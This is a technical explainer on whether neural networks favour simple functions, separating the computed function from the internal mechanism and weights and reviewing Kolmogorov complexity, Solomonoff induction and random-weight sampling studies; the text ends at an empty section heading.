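# Simple input-output functions computed by complex mechanisms in neural networks

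## The function a network computes and the mechanism that computes it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input as numbers. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed operation to the total, and passes on the result. The last layer gives the output. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

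Experiments suggest that networks favour functions with a short description. The claim that the mechanism inside a trained network is also short or tidy needs separate evidence. The *weights* are the numbers that training produces. The *mechanism* is the steps and parts by which a particular network produces its outputs. The *function* is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, however the outputs are produced. The weights determine both the mechanism and the function, but the function does not determine the mechanism, so a simple function may be computed by a complex mechanism.

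### One function, three mechanisms

The question "Is the sum of two digits even?" has 100 possible inputs, from 0 and 0 up to 9 and 9, and each gets a yes or a no. One way to answer it is to add the digits and check whether 2 divides the total. Another is to remember four cases (even with even gives yes, odd with odd gives yes, and the two mixed cases give no). A third is to look up the pair in a table that lists the answer for all 100 pairs. All three methods compute the same function because they give the same answer for every pair.

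Each of the three can be built as a network with 20 input units, ten for the first digit and ten for the second. The pair 3 and 8, for example, sets the "3" unit in the first group and the "8" unit in the second group to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. A layer of hidden units sits between the input and the output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs plus a fixed offset, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The final output should be 1 if the sum of the digits is odd and 0 if it is even.

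The rule needs two hidden units. Both take weight 1 from every odd digit and weight 0 from every even digit, so each total starts as the number of odd digits in the pair: 0, 1 or 2. The second unit also has an offset of −1, which turns its output into 0, 0 or 1. The network's output is the first unit minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1 or 0 and is right for all 100 pairs. The four-case network has four hidden units. Its "odd, then even" unit takes weight 1 from odd digits in first place and from even digits in second place, with an offset of −1, so it responds only when both conditions hold. The output adds up the units for the two mixed cases. The table network works the same way with 100 hidden units, one for each pair, and adds up the 50 units for pairs with an odd sum. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, use the term "bag of heuristics" for larger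 versions of the four-case design, in which many small rules each cover some inputs and the output is the sum of their contributions.

Different weights can also give the same mechanism. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not any step of the computation. The 100 units of the table network can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. Doubling everything that flows into a unit and halving what flows out also changes the weights but keeps the mechanism. According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), rotating, rescaling or permuting the neurons in a brain or an artificial network changes how single neurons behave but not the algorithm. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025), which treats networks as circuits, distinguishes an algorithm from the function it computes because one function may have several algorithms.

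In January 2026, Zach Furman, who argues that deep learning amounts to a search for programs, described all three layers in order: the parameters (the weights), an "effective program", and the function. He compares a network to a configurable chip, a generic grid of logic components whose configuration specifies a circuit, which in turn computes a function. Every configuration of the chip has the same length in bits, but the circuits vary enormously in complexity, because a small one leaves much of the grid unused. Similarly, if all three digit networks have 100 hidden units, each has 2,100 connection weights, but the rule network uses only two of its units, and the weights of the other 98 are all zero.

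Furman admits that it is far from obvious how to make "effective program" precise, and the digit example shows one reason. A larger network could contain both the rule network and the table network and output a weighted average of their outputs, say 70 percent of one and 30 percent of the other. Both give the same answer on all 100 pairs, so the larger network does too, whatever the weights. As the weights shift gradually from all table to all rule, the answers never change, and the mechanism doesn't switch from one to the other at any particular point. So the question of which mechanism a network uses sometimes has a graded answer. It is still a real question, because the all-table and all-rule networks plainly use different mechanisms.

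*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems with different mechanisms that no number of input-output trials at a fixed delay can tell apart. One is a recurrent network of four noisy parity units, in which signals loop back among the units. The other is a chain in which signals only move forward. At that delay, the two produce exactly the same output probabilities for every input. Their values of φ, a measure of how integrated a system is, differ, with 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four does so after about four. But in parity networks with several units unrecorded, a third of φ remains undetermined however long the recording.

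### Description length

To say that a function or a mechanism is "short" one needs a unit, and the standard one is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, starts from file compression. Fix a decompression program U, which takes a string of bits and outputs another. The complexity of a string x is then the length of the shortest input that makes U output x:

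K_U(x) = min { length of y : U(y) = x }

U may run for any length of time. To measure a function with finitely many inputs, we write its outputs in a fixed order. Written row by row with 1 for "even", the digit function alternates between 1010101010 and 0101010101 for a total of 100 bits.

The definition depends on U, the language of description. In Python the rule is `(a+b)%2==0`, which is ten characters, or 80 bits at eight bits each. A language with a built-in symbol for parity would need far fewer bits. A contrived language could have a one-symbol name for some patternless table and no short way to write parity.

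Kolmogorov observed that this dependence on the language has a limit. Shen explains it with self-extracting archives. If a friend lacks the program to decompress a file, you can send the program with it. In the same way, anything with a short description in language V has a description in a good general-purpose language U that is longer only by the length of a V-interpreter written in U, which does not grow with the string. This does not hold for every general-purpose language. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that accepts only programs written out twice in a row, which can still compute everything but doubles every description length.

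The constant by which complexity can differ between two languages matters little for a long text. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports that Kolmogorov thought the complexity of "War and Peace" would be practically the same in any reasonable language. For a table of 100 bits, however, a bound that holds only up to a constant is almost useless. Vitányi criticizes a popular method for estimating the complexity of very short strings for this reason. The theorem behind the method holds only up to a constant that he puts at well over 100 bits, while the complexities in question are below about 20. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that if two languages are fixed first, the two complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, the languages can be chosen to make the gap arbitrarily large.

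So the difference between 80 bits and 100 bits means little. But if the inputs are numbers of up to three digits instead of single digits, the table grows to a million entries, while the Python rule is still ten characters long. A difference that large remains under any sensible change of language.

Description length also can't be computed in general by any program. If it could, a short program could search through strings and print the first one with a description length above a million bits. That program would itself be a short description of the string, which is a contradiction. Shen points out that this is the old paradox of "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve words.

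One can still compute upper bounds on the length of the shortest program that prints x. The method is to run all programs up to a certain length for longer and longer, and record the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but Vitányi shows that no procedure can tell in general whether it has done so. In practice, people use an ordinary compression program, and the estimate is only as good as the compressor's ability to detect patterns. Vitányi justifies this practice by assuming that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no hidden constructs such as the digits of π.

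It is therefore much easier to prove that a function is simple than to prove that a particular function is complex. A short program for a function proves that it is simple, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes writing one as the way to get an upper bound on complexity, though there is no general way to certify that the program is the shortest. Gregory Chaitin proved that each formal theory has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on any string's complexity. Shen reproduces this theorem and roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for natural choices. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a higher complexity than that, but this cannot be proved within standard arithmetic.

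Most functions are nevertheless complex. There are 2¹⁰⁰ yes-or-no functions on the 100 pairs of digits, but fewer than 2⁸⁰ bit strings are shorter than 80 bits. So in any description language, fewer than one in a million of these functions can be described in under 80 bits.

Description length applies to mechanisms and weights as well as to functions, and a mechanism with many parts can have a short description. The table network has 100 working parts, but a few lines of code can write out all its weights because the entries follow a pattern. It is also unclear what should count as a description of a mechanism, since the full list of weights is already a runnable program. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes a test in which a program P has an "f-succinct" algorithm if P implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f is a function chosen in advance. If f is the square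 root, a network of size one million passes only if an algorithm of size 1,000 or less captures how it computes. Many networks might fail this test even though what they compute can be described in one line.

### Priors, and Solomonoff induction

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data come in. On the standard Bayesian view, as Sterkenburg describes it, the prior expresses the learner's assumptions about the world, which will work well in some circumstances and badly in others.

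Solomonoff induction is the best-known attempt at a prior for all purposes. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a way to predict the next symbol of a sequence using every program that could have produced the sequence so far. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give the prior probability of a string z as the sum of these weights over all the minimal programs whose output begins with z, so a string is likely if many short programs produce it. This is also the probability that a universal computer's output begins with z when its input is a stream of coin flips. The shortest programs dominate the sum, so *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, puts the probability at roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the string.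 No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence in which every next symbol is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, and the predictor never learns that sequence.

A neural network has a prior over functions in a similar sense. The prior probability of a function is how often the network computes it when the weights are drawn at random, before any training. Experiments with small networks suggest that this prior gives higher probability to functions with short descriptions.

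In both settings, the probability of a function is a total over everything that computes it. For the digit function, Solomonoff's sum includes the rule, the four cases and the table, and the rule dominates because it is shortest. With random weights, each mechanism contributes according to how many weight settings produce it, so the shortest may not contribute the most. Furman grants that "short program" and "simple function" coincide by definition in Solomonoff induction. He argues that they can differ elsewhere, because a function counts as simple if any short program for it exists, whereas training works only with the current implementation and nearby weight settings.

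### Agreement on every input, agreement on the training inputs

Suppose training uses 60 of the 100 digit pairs and two networks both make no errors on those 60. They may still compute different functions. Either output is possible on each of the other 40 pairs, so 2⁴⁰ functions, about a trillion, match parity on the training pairs.

A network that stores the 60 training answers and outputs "no" for everything else computes a different function from a network that applies the rule, though people often describe them as two ways of doing the same thing. The memorising network gives the wrong answer to every even pair outside its list, so testing it on those pairs would reveal the difference. Its function is also harder to describe than parity, because the description has to record which pairs were in the training set. A preference for simple functions would therefore favour the rule over this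 partial table. But the same preference cannot distinguish the rule from a full table of 100 entries, because the two mechanisms compute the same function, which has a single description length.

Many disputes depend on whether a claim is about the function or the mechanism. The argument that training is biased towards simple functions, and so avoids lookup tables, applies to tables that cover only the training data, but not to tables, or collections of small rules, that get every input right. When a reader of Furman's essay said that the claim about networks and good generalisation (performance on inputs outside the training set) is ultimately about the learned function, Furman agreed. He argues for looking at programs as well because two weight settings with identical functions can behave quite differently under further training.

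Whether two networks compute the same function depends on which inputs count, too. The rule network and the table network agree on all 100 pairs, but an experimenter can also switch on "3" and "5" together in the first group, with "8" in the second. The rule network then counts two odd digits and outputs 0, while the table network matches two of its odd-sum entries and outputs 2. The networks compute the same function only if such inputs are excluded. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all. 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts, so any claim of full agreement rests on a proof or on extrapolation from a sample.

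### Questions for a claim that a network is simple

If someone reports that a network trained on digit sums "found a simple solution", "simple" could describe the function, the mechanism or the weights. A simple mechanism could be one with few parts or one with a short description. The claim could cover the 60 training pairs, all 100 pairs, or any values that can be fed into the input units. Description length also depends on the language used, so a mechanism with a shorter description than the alternatives in one language may not have one in another if the difference is small.

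Compressing the network's answers gives an upper bound on the complexity of the function. Identifying the mechanism generally requires recording from the hidden units or intervening on them. A perfect score on the 40 unseen pairs gives some evidence about the mechanism. It counts against a plain lookup table, since training supplied no entries for those pairs, but it is consistent with both the two-unit network and the four-unit network.

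## Finding out whether the computed function is simple

Researchers can test whether a kind of network favours simple functions by choosing a task small enough to list every input, setting the weights at random many times, and recording the function each network computes. They then check whether the functions that appear most often are the simple ones. The physicist Ard Louis's group at the University of Oxford has run several versions of this experiment since 2018. The basic version doesn't require training the network or examining its internal workings.

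### Drawing networks at random

A network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, can receive 2⁷ = 128 input patterns. Its single output counts as 1 if it is positive and as 0 otherwise. Listing the outputs for all the patterns in numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111, gives a string of 128 bits called the truth table, which is a complete record of the function. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If random weights produced each function with equal probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of seeing any function twice in a hundred million draws would be below one in 10²². So even one repeat in that many draws is strong evidence that some functions are more likely than others.

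The next step is to estimate the description length of each string. Since no program can compute the true value, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, adapted a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It cuts the string into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything that came before. A regular string gives few pieces. For a string x of n bits that cuts into N(x) pieces, the estimate is

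K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) · [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

For a 128-bit table, log₂(n) is 7, so each piece adds 7 bits. The two constant functions, all zeros and all ones, get the value 7 by definition. The function that copies the last input has the table 010101…, which divides into "0", "1" and the remainder, because the remainder only repeats the pattern. Reading the table in either direction gives three pieces, so its value is 21 bits.

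Working a few cases by hand also shows where the measure is weak. It also assigns 21 bits to copying the first input, but it assigns 28 to copying the second, although these functions differ only in how we number the inputs. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, splits into 13 pieces and gets 91 bits, although one line of code computes it for any number of inputs.

The last step is to plot each function's share of the draws against its estimated complexity. If random weights are biased towards simple functions, the functions drawn often will all have low estimated complexity.

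### Why frequent functions should be simple

Dingle and colleagues had a reason to expect this pattern before anyone tried it on neural networks. They consider any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as the rule by which an RNA molecule with a given sequence folds into a shape. For a neural network, the input to the rule is the whole list of weights and the output is the truth table. They argue that for many such rules the probability P(x) that a random input gives the output x obeys

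P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

where K̃(x) is the estimated complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the rule but not on x. Complexity rises in equal steps while the ceiling on the probability falls by equal factors.

The argument starts with a program that applies the rule to every input and counts how often each output occurs. A standard code uses those counts to assign each output x a codeword of 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, where P(x) is the fraction of inputs that produce x. If an eighth of the inputs produce x, its codeword is four bits long. The program and the codeword together specify the output, so if the program is short, every frequent output has a short description.

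Dingle and colleagues set the constant a to log₂ of the number of outputs divided by the highest complexity among them, and set b to zero by default. If the highest estimate for our truth tables were 128 bits, a would be 1. The ceiling would then be 2⁻⁷ for a constant function, 2⁻²¹ (about one in two million) for copying the last input, 2⁻⁹¹ for parity and 2⁻¹²⁸ for the most complex tables.

The bound has five conditions. The rule must have a short description compared with a typical output. Its possible inputs must far outnumber its outputs, and it must have many outputs. It must be nonlinear, and it must not produce many outputs whose pattern a compressor misses, such as the digits of π. Networks plausibly meet all five. Describing the rule only takes instructions for filling an architecture with weights and running it on every input. Those instructions hardly grow as the network gains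 inputs, whereas the output, a truth table, doubles in length with each one.

However, the bound does not establish that any particular system has a bias. Dingle and colleagues built two rules from 32-by-32 matrices, and in both, fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs took up more than half of the inputs. Only the rule whose matrix had limited complexity favoured simple outputs. The other used a random matrix, which takes many bits to write down. So a system can strongly favour some outputs for reasons unrelated to simplicity. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein shapes, financial models and neural networks among the systems that do favour simple outputs, but *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* describes which systems will do so as an open question. Researchers therefore had to test neural networks directly, by sampling weights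 and examining the functions they produced.

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, which has about 2,000 adjustable numbers. As in the digit networks, the activation function (the operation each hidden unit applies to its total) is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. They drew the weights 100 million times for the plot of probability against complexity, and ten billion times for one ranking of functions by frequency. Bell-shaped and flat distributions of weights, with several spreads, gave almost the same ranking.

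Some functions came up far more often than others. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, so the most common function made up about 1.1 percent of draws and the tenth about 0.11 percent. The fit is impressive because the formula has no adjustable constants. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend it to all 2¹²⁸ functions and estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. But ten billion draws can't measure probabilities below about one in ten billion, so most of that range is extrapolation.

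Every high-probability function had a low Lempel-Ziv value. The plot omits functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance in 100 million draws is little evidence of how rare a function is. The order in which the inputs are listed could have affected the Lempel-Ziv values, as it does for the function that copies the second input, but Valle Pérez and colleagues judge the effect negligible for simple orderings. Probability also fell with complexity when they repeated the plot with other measures, including the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function and how often the output changes when one or two inputs flip.

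Larger networks have too many inputs for a truth table. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore took 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images, and recorded how 250 random networks of a type common in image recognition sorted them into two classes. They measured a labelling's complexity as the share of images that have a close neighbour with the opposite label. Simpler labellings were more probable. This evidence is less direct, because the probabilities came from a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The formula agreed well with a direct sample of ten million networks, but that check covered only ten images.

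### A proof for the smallest network

Counting draws shows that a bias exists but doesn't explain its source. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the explanation for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. The perceptron in the proof has no offset, so it outputs 1 whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of input patterns for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of inputs.

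Two inputs are enough to see why. Let the weights have sizes 3 and 2, and let chance decide the signs.

- With +3 and +2, the patterns 10, 01 and 11 give positive sums, so three patterns get a 1.
- With +3 and −2, the patterns 10 and 11 do, so two patterns get a 1.
- With −3 and +2, only 01 does.
- With −3 and −2, none does.

Each choice of signs gives a different count, and all four choices are equally likely. The proof shows that the same holds for any weight sizes and any number of inputs.

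With seven inputs, each count from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128. Only one function never outputs 1, so it has the full 1/128. A perceptron can compute seven functions that output 1 exactly once, and they share 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. For each count near 64, far more functions share the 1/128. A function whose outputs are nearly all the same therefore has a much higher probability than a typical function with an even mixture. These nearly constant functions have low entropy, a measure that is highest when half the outputs are 1.

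Low entropy also limits how long a logical formula for the function needs to be. The bound that Mingard and colleagues derive implies that at least 7 percent of random seven-input perceptrons compute a function that can be written with fewer than 64 logical connectives. If all 2¹²⁸ truth tables were equally likely, the share would be about one in 10¹⁹.

Entropy is a crude measure of simplicity. The table 010101… has the highest possible entropy but is very regular. Mingard and colleagues found that functions with the same number of 1s also differ in probability, and in some cases those with low Lempel-Ziv complexity are clearly more likely, but the theorem does not cover this. They also proved that each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy if the layers are infinitely wide. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already tested whether entropy alone could account for the bias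 towards simple functions by training small networks on functions with exactly as many 1s as 0s. The error on the whole table still tended to rise with the function's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### From random weights to trained networks

Networks are trained before they are used, so these results about random weights matter only if training preserves the odds of getting each function. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses small random batches of examples. Many weight settings give no errors on the training data. If SGD reaches one of them more or less at random, its chance of finding a given function is proportional to the function's volume, which is the share of those settings that compute it.

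Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on the seven-input network with a target function of Lempel-Ziv complexity 84. They trained on 118 of the table's 128 rows, so 1,024 functions fit the training data, one for each way of filling in the other ten rows. They counted how often training from random starting weights ended at each function and compared these frequencies with the probabilities from the formula for infinitely wide networks. The two agreed closely, with some scatter.

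The agreement warrants some caution. Plain SGD failed to reach zero error on this task, so the comparison used Adam, another common training method, and a variant of SGD that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong. The agreement also became much worse when the formula used a smaller variance for the weights. In the image networks, the trained weights had about a tenth of the variance used in the formula, which Valle Pérez and colleagues took as a possible sign that SGD finds better solutions than volume alone would predict.

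*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that a careful study of many data sets and architectures found the two probabilities equal "to first order", and it shows the same for the seven-input system. The match is approximate, as the title of a summary for general readers, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, indicates. In Bayesian terms, a function's volume before training is its prior, the training data rule out every function that makes an error on them, and SGD picks each remaining function with probability roughly proportional to its prior.

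If that is right, the prior should also predict how well a network does on new inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used it to calculate an upper bound on the expected error for several image datasets, each of which they had sorted into two classes. For handwritten digits, the bound was 13.4 percent and the measured error was 2.3 percent. For CIFAR10, the bound was 48.5 percent and the measured error was 32.0 percent. The bounds rank the datasets correctly, but the one for CIFAR10 is barely below the 50 percent error expected from guessing.

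### Turning the bias down

ReLU networks are strongly biased towards simple functions however widely their weights are spread. This made it hard to show that the bias causes good performance, since some other property of the network might be responsible. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh, an activation function shaped like a flattened S. As the weights of a deep tanh network spread more widely, its bias towards simple functions weakens and it moves from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

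The networks had ten layers of 40 units, with the spread (standard deviation) varied from 1 to 8. At a spread of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. After training on 64 of the 128 rows, networks with a spread of 8 did significantly worse on the other 64 than networks with a spread of 1 when the target function was simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex. A learner that picks at random among all functions that fit the 64 training rows did no better than chance on any target.

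A spread of 8 does harm, even though the simplest functions still had a probability about 10²⁵ times the average, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex functions together outweigh the simple ones unless the probability of each function halves with each extra bit. At a spread of 1 the two effects cancel, and the chance of drawing some function of complexity K is nearly the same for every K. At a spread of 8 the probabilities fall too slowly, and most of the total probability goes to complex functions.

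The fact that each simple function is more likely than each complex one doesn't imply that a random network will probably compute a simple function, as Dingle and colleagues warned in 2018. The flat distribution supports the first claim but contradicts the second, because an untrained network of the favourable kind is about as likely to compute a function of middling complexity as a simple one. Simple functions become the more likely result only once training data have excluded most of the complex functions. In one test with 100 training rows, Mingard and colleagues drew 10,000 solutions for each kind of network. No solution at a spread of 1 had a complexity much above 70, and none at a spread of 8 had a complexity much below 70.

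Any claim that neural networks favour simple functions should therefore specify the activation function and, for tanh, the spread of the weights. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of noisy parity tasks, even mentions networks from 2025 with specialised activation functions that induce a bias towards complexity instead. Whether such a bias is desirable depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) credits Damien Teney and colleagues with showing that a built-in preference for simplicity helps on image tasks, and then sets out to distinguish its role in different types of image task.

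### Simple functions with little volume

The bound of Dingle and colleagues is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so it rules out complex functions being common but allows simple functions to be arbitrarily rare. For example, no choice of weights makes a perceptron compute the parity of two inputs, so that function has probability zero despite its short description. A less extreme example is copying a binary number digit by digit. The instruction is short, but nothing in a fully connected network (where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer) ties the treatment of one digit to the treatment of the next, so the weights for each digit have to come out right separately.

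The best reply is from Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020). In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, they accept that simple but improbable outputs exist and ask how often a random draw will produce one. Their example is two RNA shapes with the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, one of which is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rare shape needs several isolated bonds, which are hard to form. Only specially ordered sequences produce it, and these are scarce because most strings have no pattern. The most complex sequence that produced it had an estimated complexity of 8.6 bits, against 21.4 for the common shape.

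Because of that scarcity, all the outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below the ceiling (at least 2^Δ times lower) together have a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to an unknown constant factor. For Δ = 10 that is roughly one in 500. The limit held approximately in the several systems the team tested, including a seven-input perceptron and the two-layer network of Valle Pérez and colleagues.

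The reply is sound but limited. Weights drawn at random will nearly always give a function whose probability is near the ceiling for its complexity. But Dingle and colleagues say that the limit does not place every function of a given complexity near the ceiling, so we can't use the reply to determine whether a network is likely to compute a particular simple function, such as parity.

The lack of a lower bound also separates a network's prior from Solomonoff's, which gives every output a probability of at least 2^(−K), so simple outputs are never rare. Sterkenburg lists work by Mingard's group among several recent attempts to explain deep learning with Solomonoff induction. The comparison holds for the upper bound, but a network may give almost no volume to a function that Solomonoff's prior ranks highly.

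### Retests of the volume account

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings with no training errors, those that do well on new inputs occupy far more volume than those that do badly, so SGD's own bias is secondary. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network made no training errors, and the networks they found did worse on new inputs than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with a technique from molecular physics. In many of their cases, the largest volume belonged to networks that did at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one example the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

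Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had stopped at 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. Peleg and Hein stopped there because they drew weights until the network fit every example. This takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and p falls rapidly as the training set grows.

Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between using networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. The networks sorted images of digits or clothing into ten classes, with training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images. The researchers wanted to know how many weight settings get a given number of training images and a given number of test images right. Plain sampling would never reach the rare combinations of scores, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It moves through the settings by flipping a few weights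 at a time and keeps a running estimate of the number of settings for each combination. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the algorithm is less likely to move to combinations with higher estimates. Once the visits are spread evenly across combinations, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers.

Across three architectures and both sets of images, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This reconciles the earlier results, because SGD contributes something that volume does not explain when there are only a few dozen examples, but volume accounts for more of the outcome as the data increases. It also fits the close agreement Valle Pérez and colleagues found, since their training sets covered 92 percent of all possible inputs. Still, 600 images is a small training set, and few practical networks have weights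 that take only two values.

Pakman and colleagues prefer to say that the architecture gives simple functions more volume, which helps whenever the right answer is simple. They don't regard volume as the deeper explanation, because whether a solution does well on new inputs depends on which inputs those are. The claim that good solutions have large volume is therefore partly a claim about the test.

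### Measures other than compression

Every result so far depends on how simplicity is measured. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures and found that they correlate but differ in which regularities they detect. They say it is still an open question which measure best matches the regularities of real data.

Parity has a one-line program, so it is simple by description length once the number of inputs is large. By sensitivity, however, it is as complex as a function can be, because flipping any single input changes the output. It is also hard to learn. *Sometimes less is more* attributes this difficulty to the fact that parity over several inputs does not break down into correlations among fewer of them, so a learner gains nothing from partial progress. The same paper reports work from 2026 on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and functions that depend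 on only a few of their inputs. In that work, transformers preferred simple functions so strongly that one can construct noisy data sets from which they fail to learn. Networks therefore seem to favour functions that are simple in the sense that their output changes little when the input changes a little, which overlaps with having a short program but is not the same.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (May 2026) approximates the function a network has learned with a polynomial and treats high-degree terms as complexity. If we write the inputs as +1 and −1, copying one input is a polynomial of degree one. The parity of seven inputs is, apart from its sign, the product of all seven, so it has degree seven. Under a penalty on high degree, parity therefore counts as complex, no matter how short its program is.

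The polynomial measure has two practical advantages over Lempel-Ziv compression. It does not need a complete truth table, so it can handle large trained networks. It also varies smoothly with the weights, so a training procedure can include it as a penalty to push a network towards simpler functions. The number of pieces in a compressed string provides no useful gradient for this. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* takes a related approach for images and measures simplicity by frequency. A function that changes rapidly with its input has more high-frequency content. The paper notes that earlier measures for images relied on carefully controlled data sets.

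The polynomial paper explicitly treats simplicity as a property of the learned function rather than of the weights, and aims for a measure that stays the same when different weights compute the same function. Such a measure is well suited to studying functions, but it cannot distinguish two mechanisms with identical outputs.

### What the experiments recorded

The same holds for the truth tables in the sampling experiments, where the rule network and the table network of the digit example would count as one function. None of the experiments on neural networks described here traced the steps by which a network reached its answers. Two of them measured properties of the weights. Dingle and colleagues compressed the weight lists of their perceptron in 2020, and Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the spread of the weights after training. Neither measurement identifies a mechanism, and drawing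 conclusions about the weights from a large volume requires a separate argument.

| Year | Study | Networks | What the experiments recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Valle Pérez and colleagues | Random and trained, with seven inputs or images | Truth tables, image labels, errors on new inputs, spread of trained weights |
| 2019 | Mingard and colleagues | Random perceptrons and networks with one hidden layer | Truth tables and the number of 1s in them |
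| 2020 | Dingle and colleagues | Perceptron with coarsely rounded weights, two-layer network | Truth tables, compressibility of the perceptron's weights |
| 2023 | Mingard and colleagues | Random and trained tanh and ReLU networks | Truth tables, errors on rows outside the training set |
| 2026 | Pakman and colleagues | Image classifiers with weights of +1 or −1 | Number of correct answers on training and test images |

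## Deciding what a simple function tells you about the weights

The probabilities measured in the sampling experiments are totals. For a function f,

P(f) = the sum of P(w) over all weight settings w that compute f

If all weight settings are equally likely, the probability P(f) of a function f is its volume, meaning the fraction of weight settings that compute it. A large volume doesn't show what those settings have in common apart from their outputs.

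Writing out the weights of a hypothetical network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. If a randomly chosen setting has a 2⁻²⁰ chance (about one in a million) of computing a particular function, then 2⁷⁹⁸⁰ settings compute it. Specifying a typical one takes another 7,980 bits, even for someone who already knows the function. A clever code can't do much better because, as with the digit functions, there are too few short bit strings. At most one in 1,024 of these settings can have a description more than ten bits shorter than 7,980 bits.

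A complex function in the same network might have probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, which means 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings of the weights compute it. Identifying the function then takes about 7,000 bits and identifying the setting takes another 1,000, for the same total of 8,000. So the weights of a typical network are just as incompressible when its function is simple as when it is complex, but when the function is simple, less of the information in them concerns the function.

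Some weight settings for a simple function have a short description. If we list all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ settings in numerical order, "the first one that computes f" identifies a single setting and takes hardly more bits than describing f. But random draws would practically never produce that setting, because it is only one of the 2⁷⁹⁸⁰ that compute f.

### One core or many arrangements

The 7,980 bits can be left over for very different reasons. Suppose first that the function depends only on a core of five weights, and that the first four bits of each must have particular values. The core fixes 20 bits and leaves the other 7,980 free. Every network that computes the function contains this core.

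Suppose instead that there are 2⁵⁰⁰ unrelated arrangements. Each one fixes 65 weights completely, which is 520 bits, and leaves the rest free, so its volume is 2⁻⁵²⁰. If no two arrangements overlap, their total volume is 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁵²⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, the same as for the core.

Telling these two cases apart requires inspecting the weights. Sampling outputs isn't enough, because the function turns up about once in a million draws in both. With a compact core, any two successful draws share the same 20 bits. With many arrangements, two successful draws almost certainly have different ones, and specifying the working part of either takes about 520 bits.

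### Levin's coding theorem

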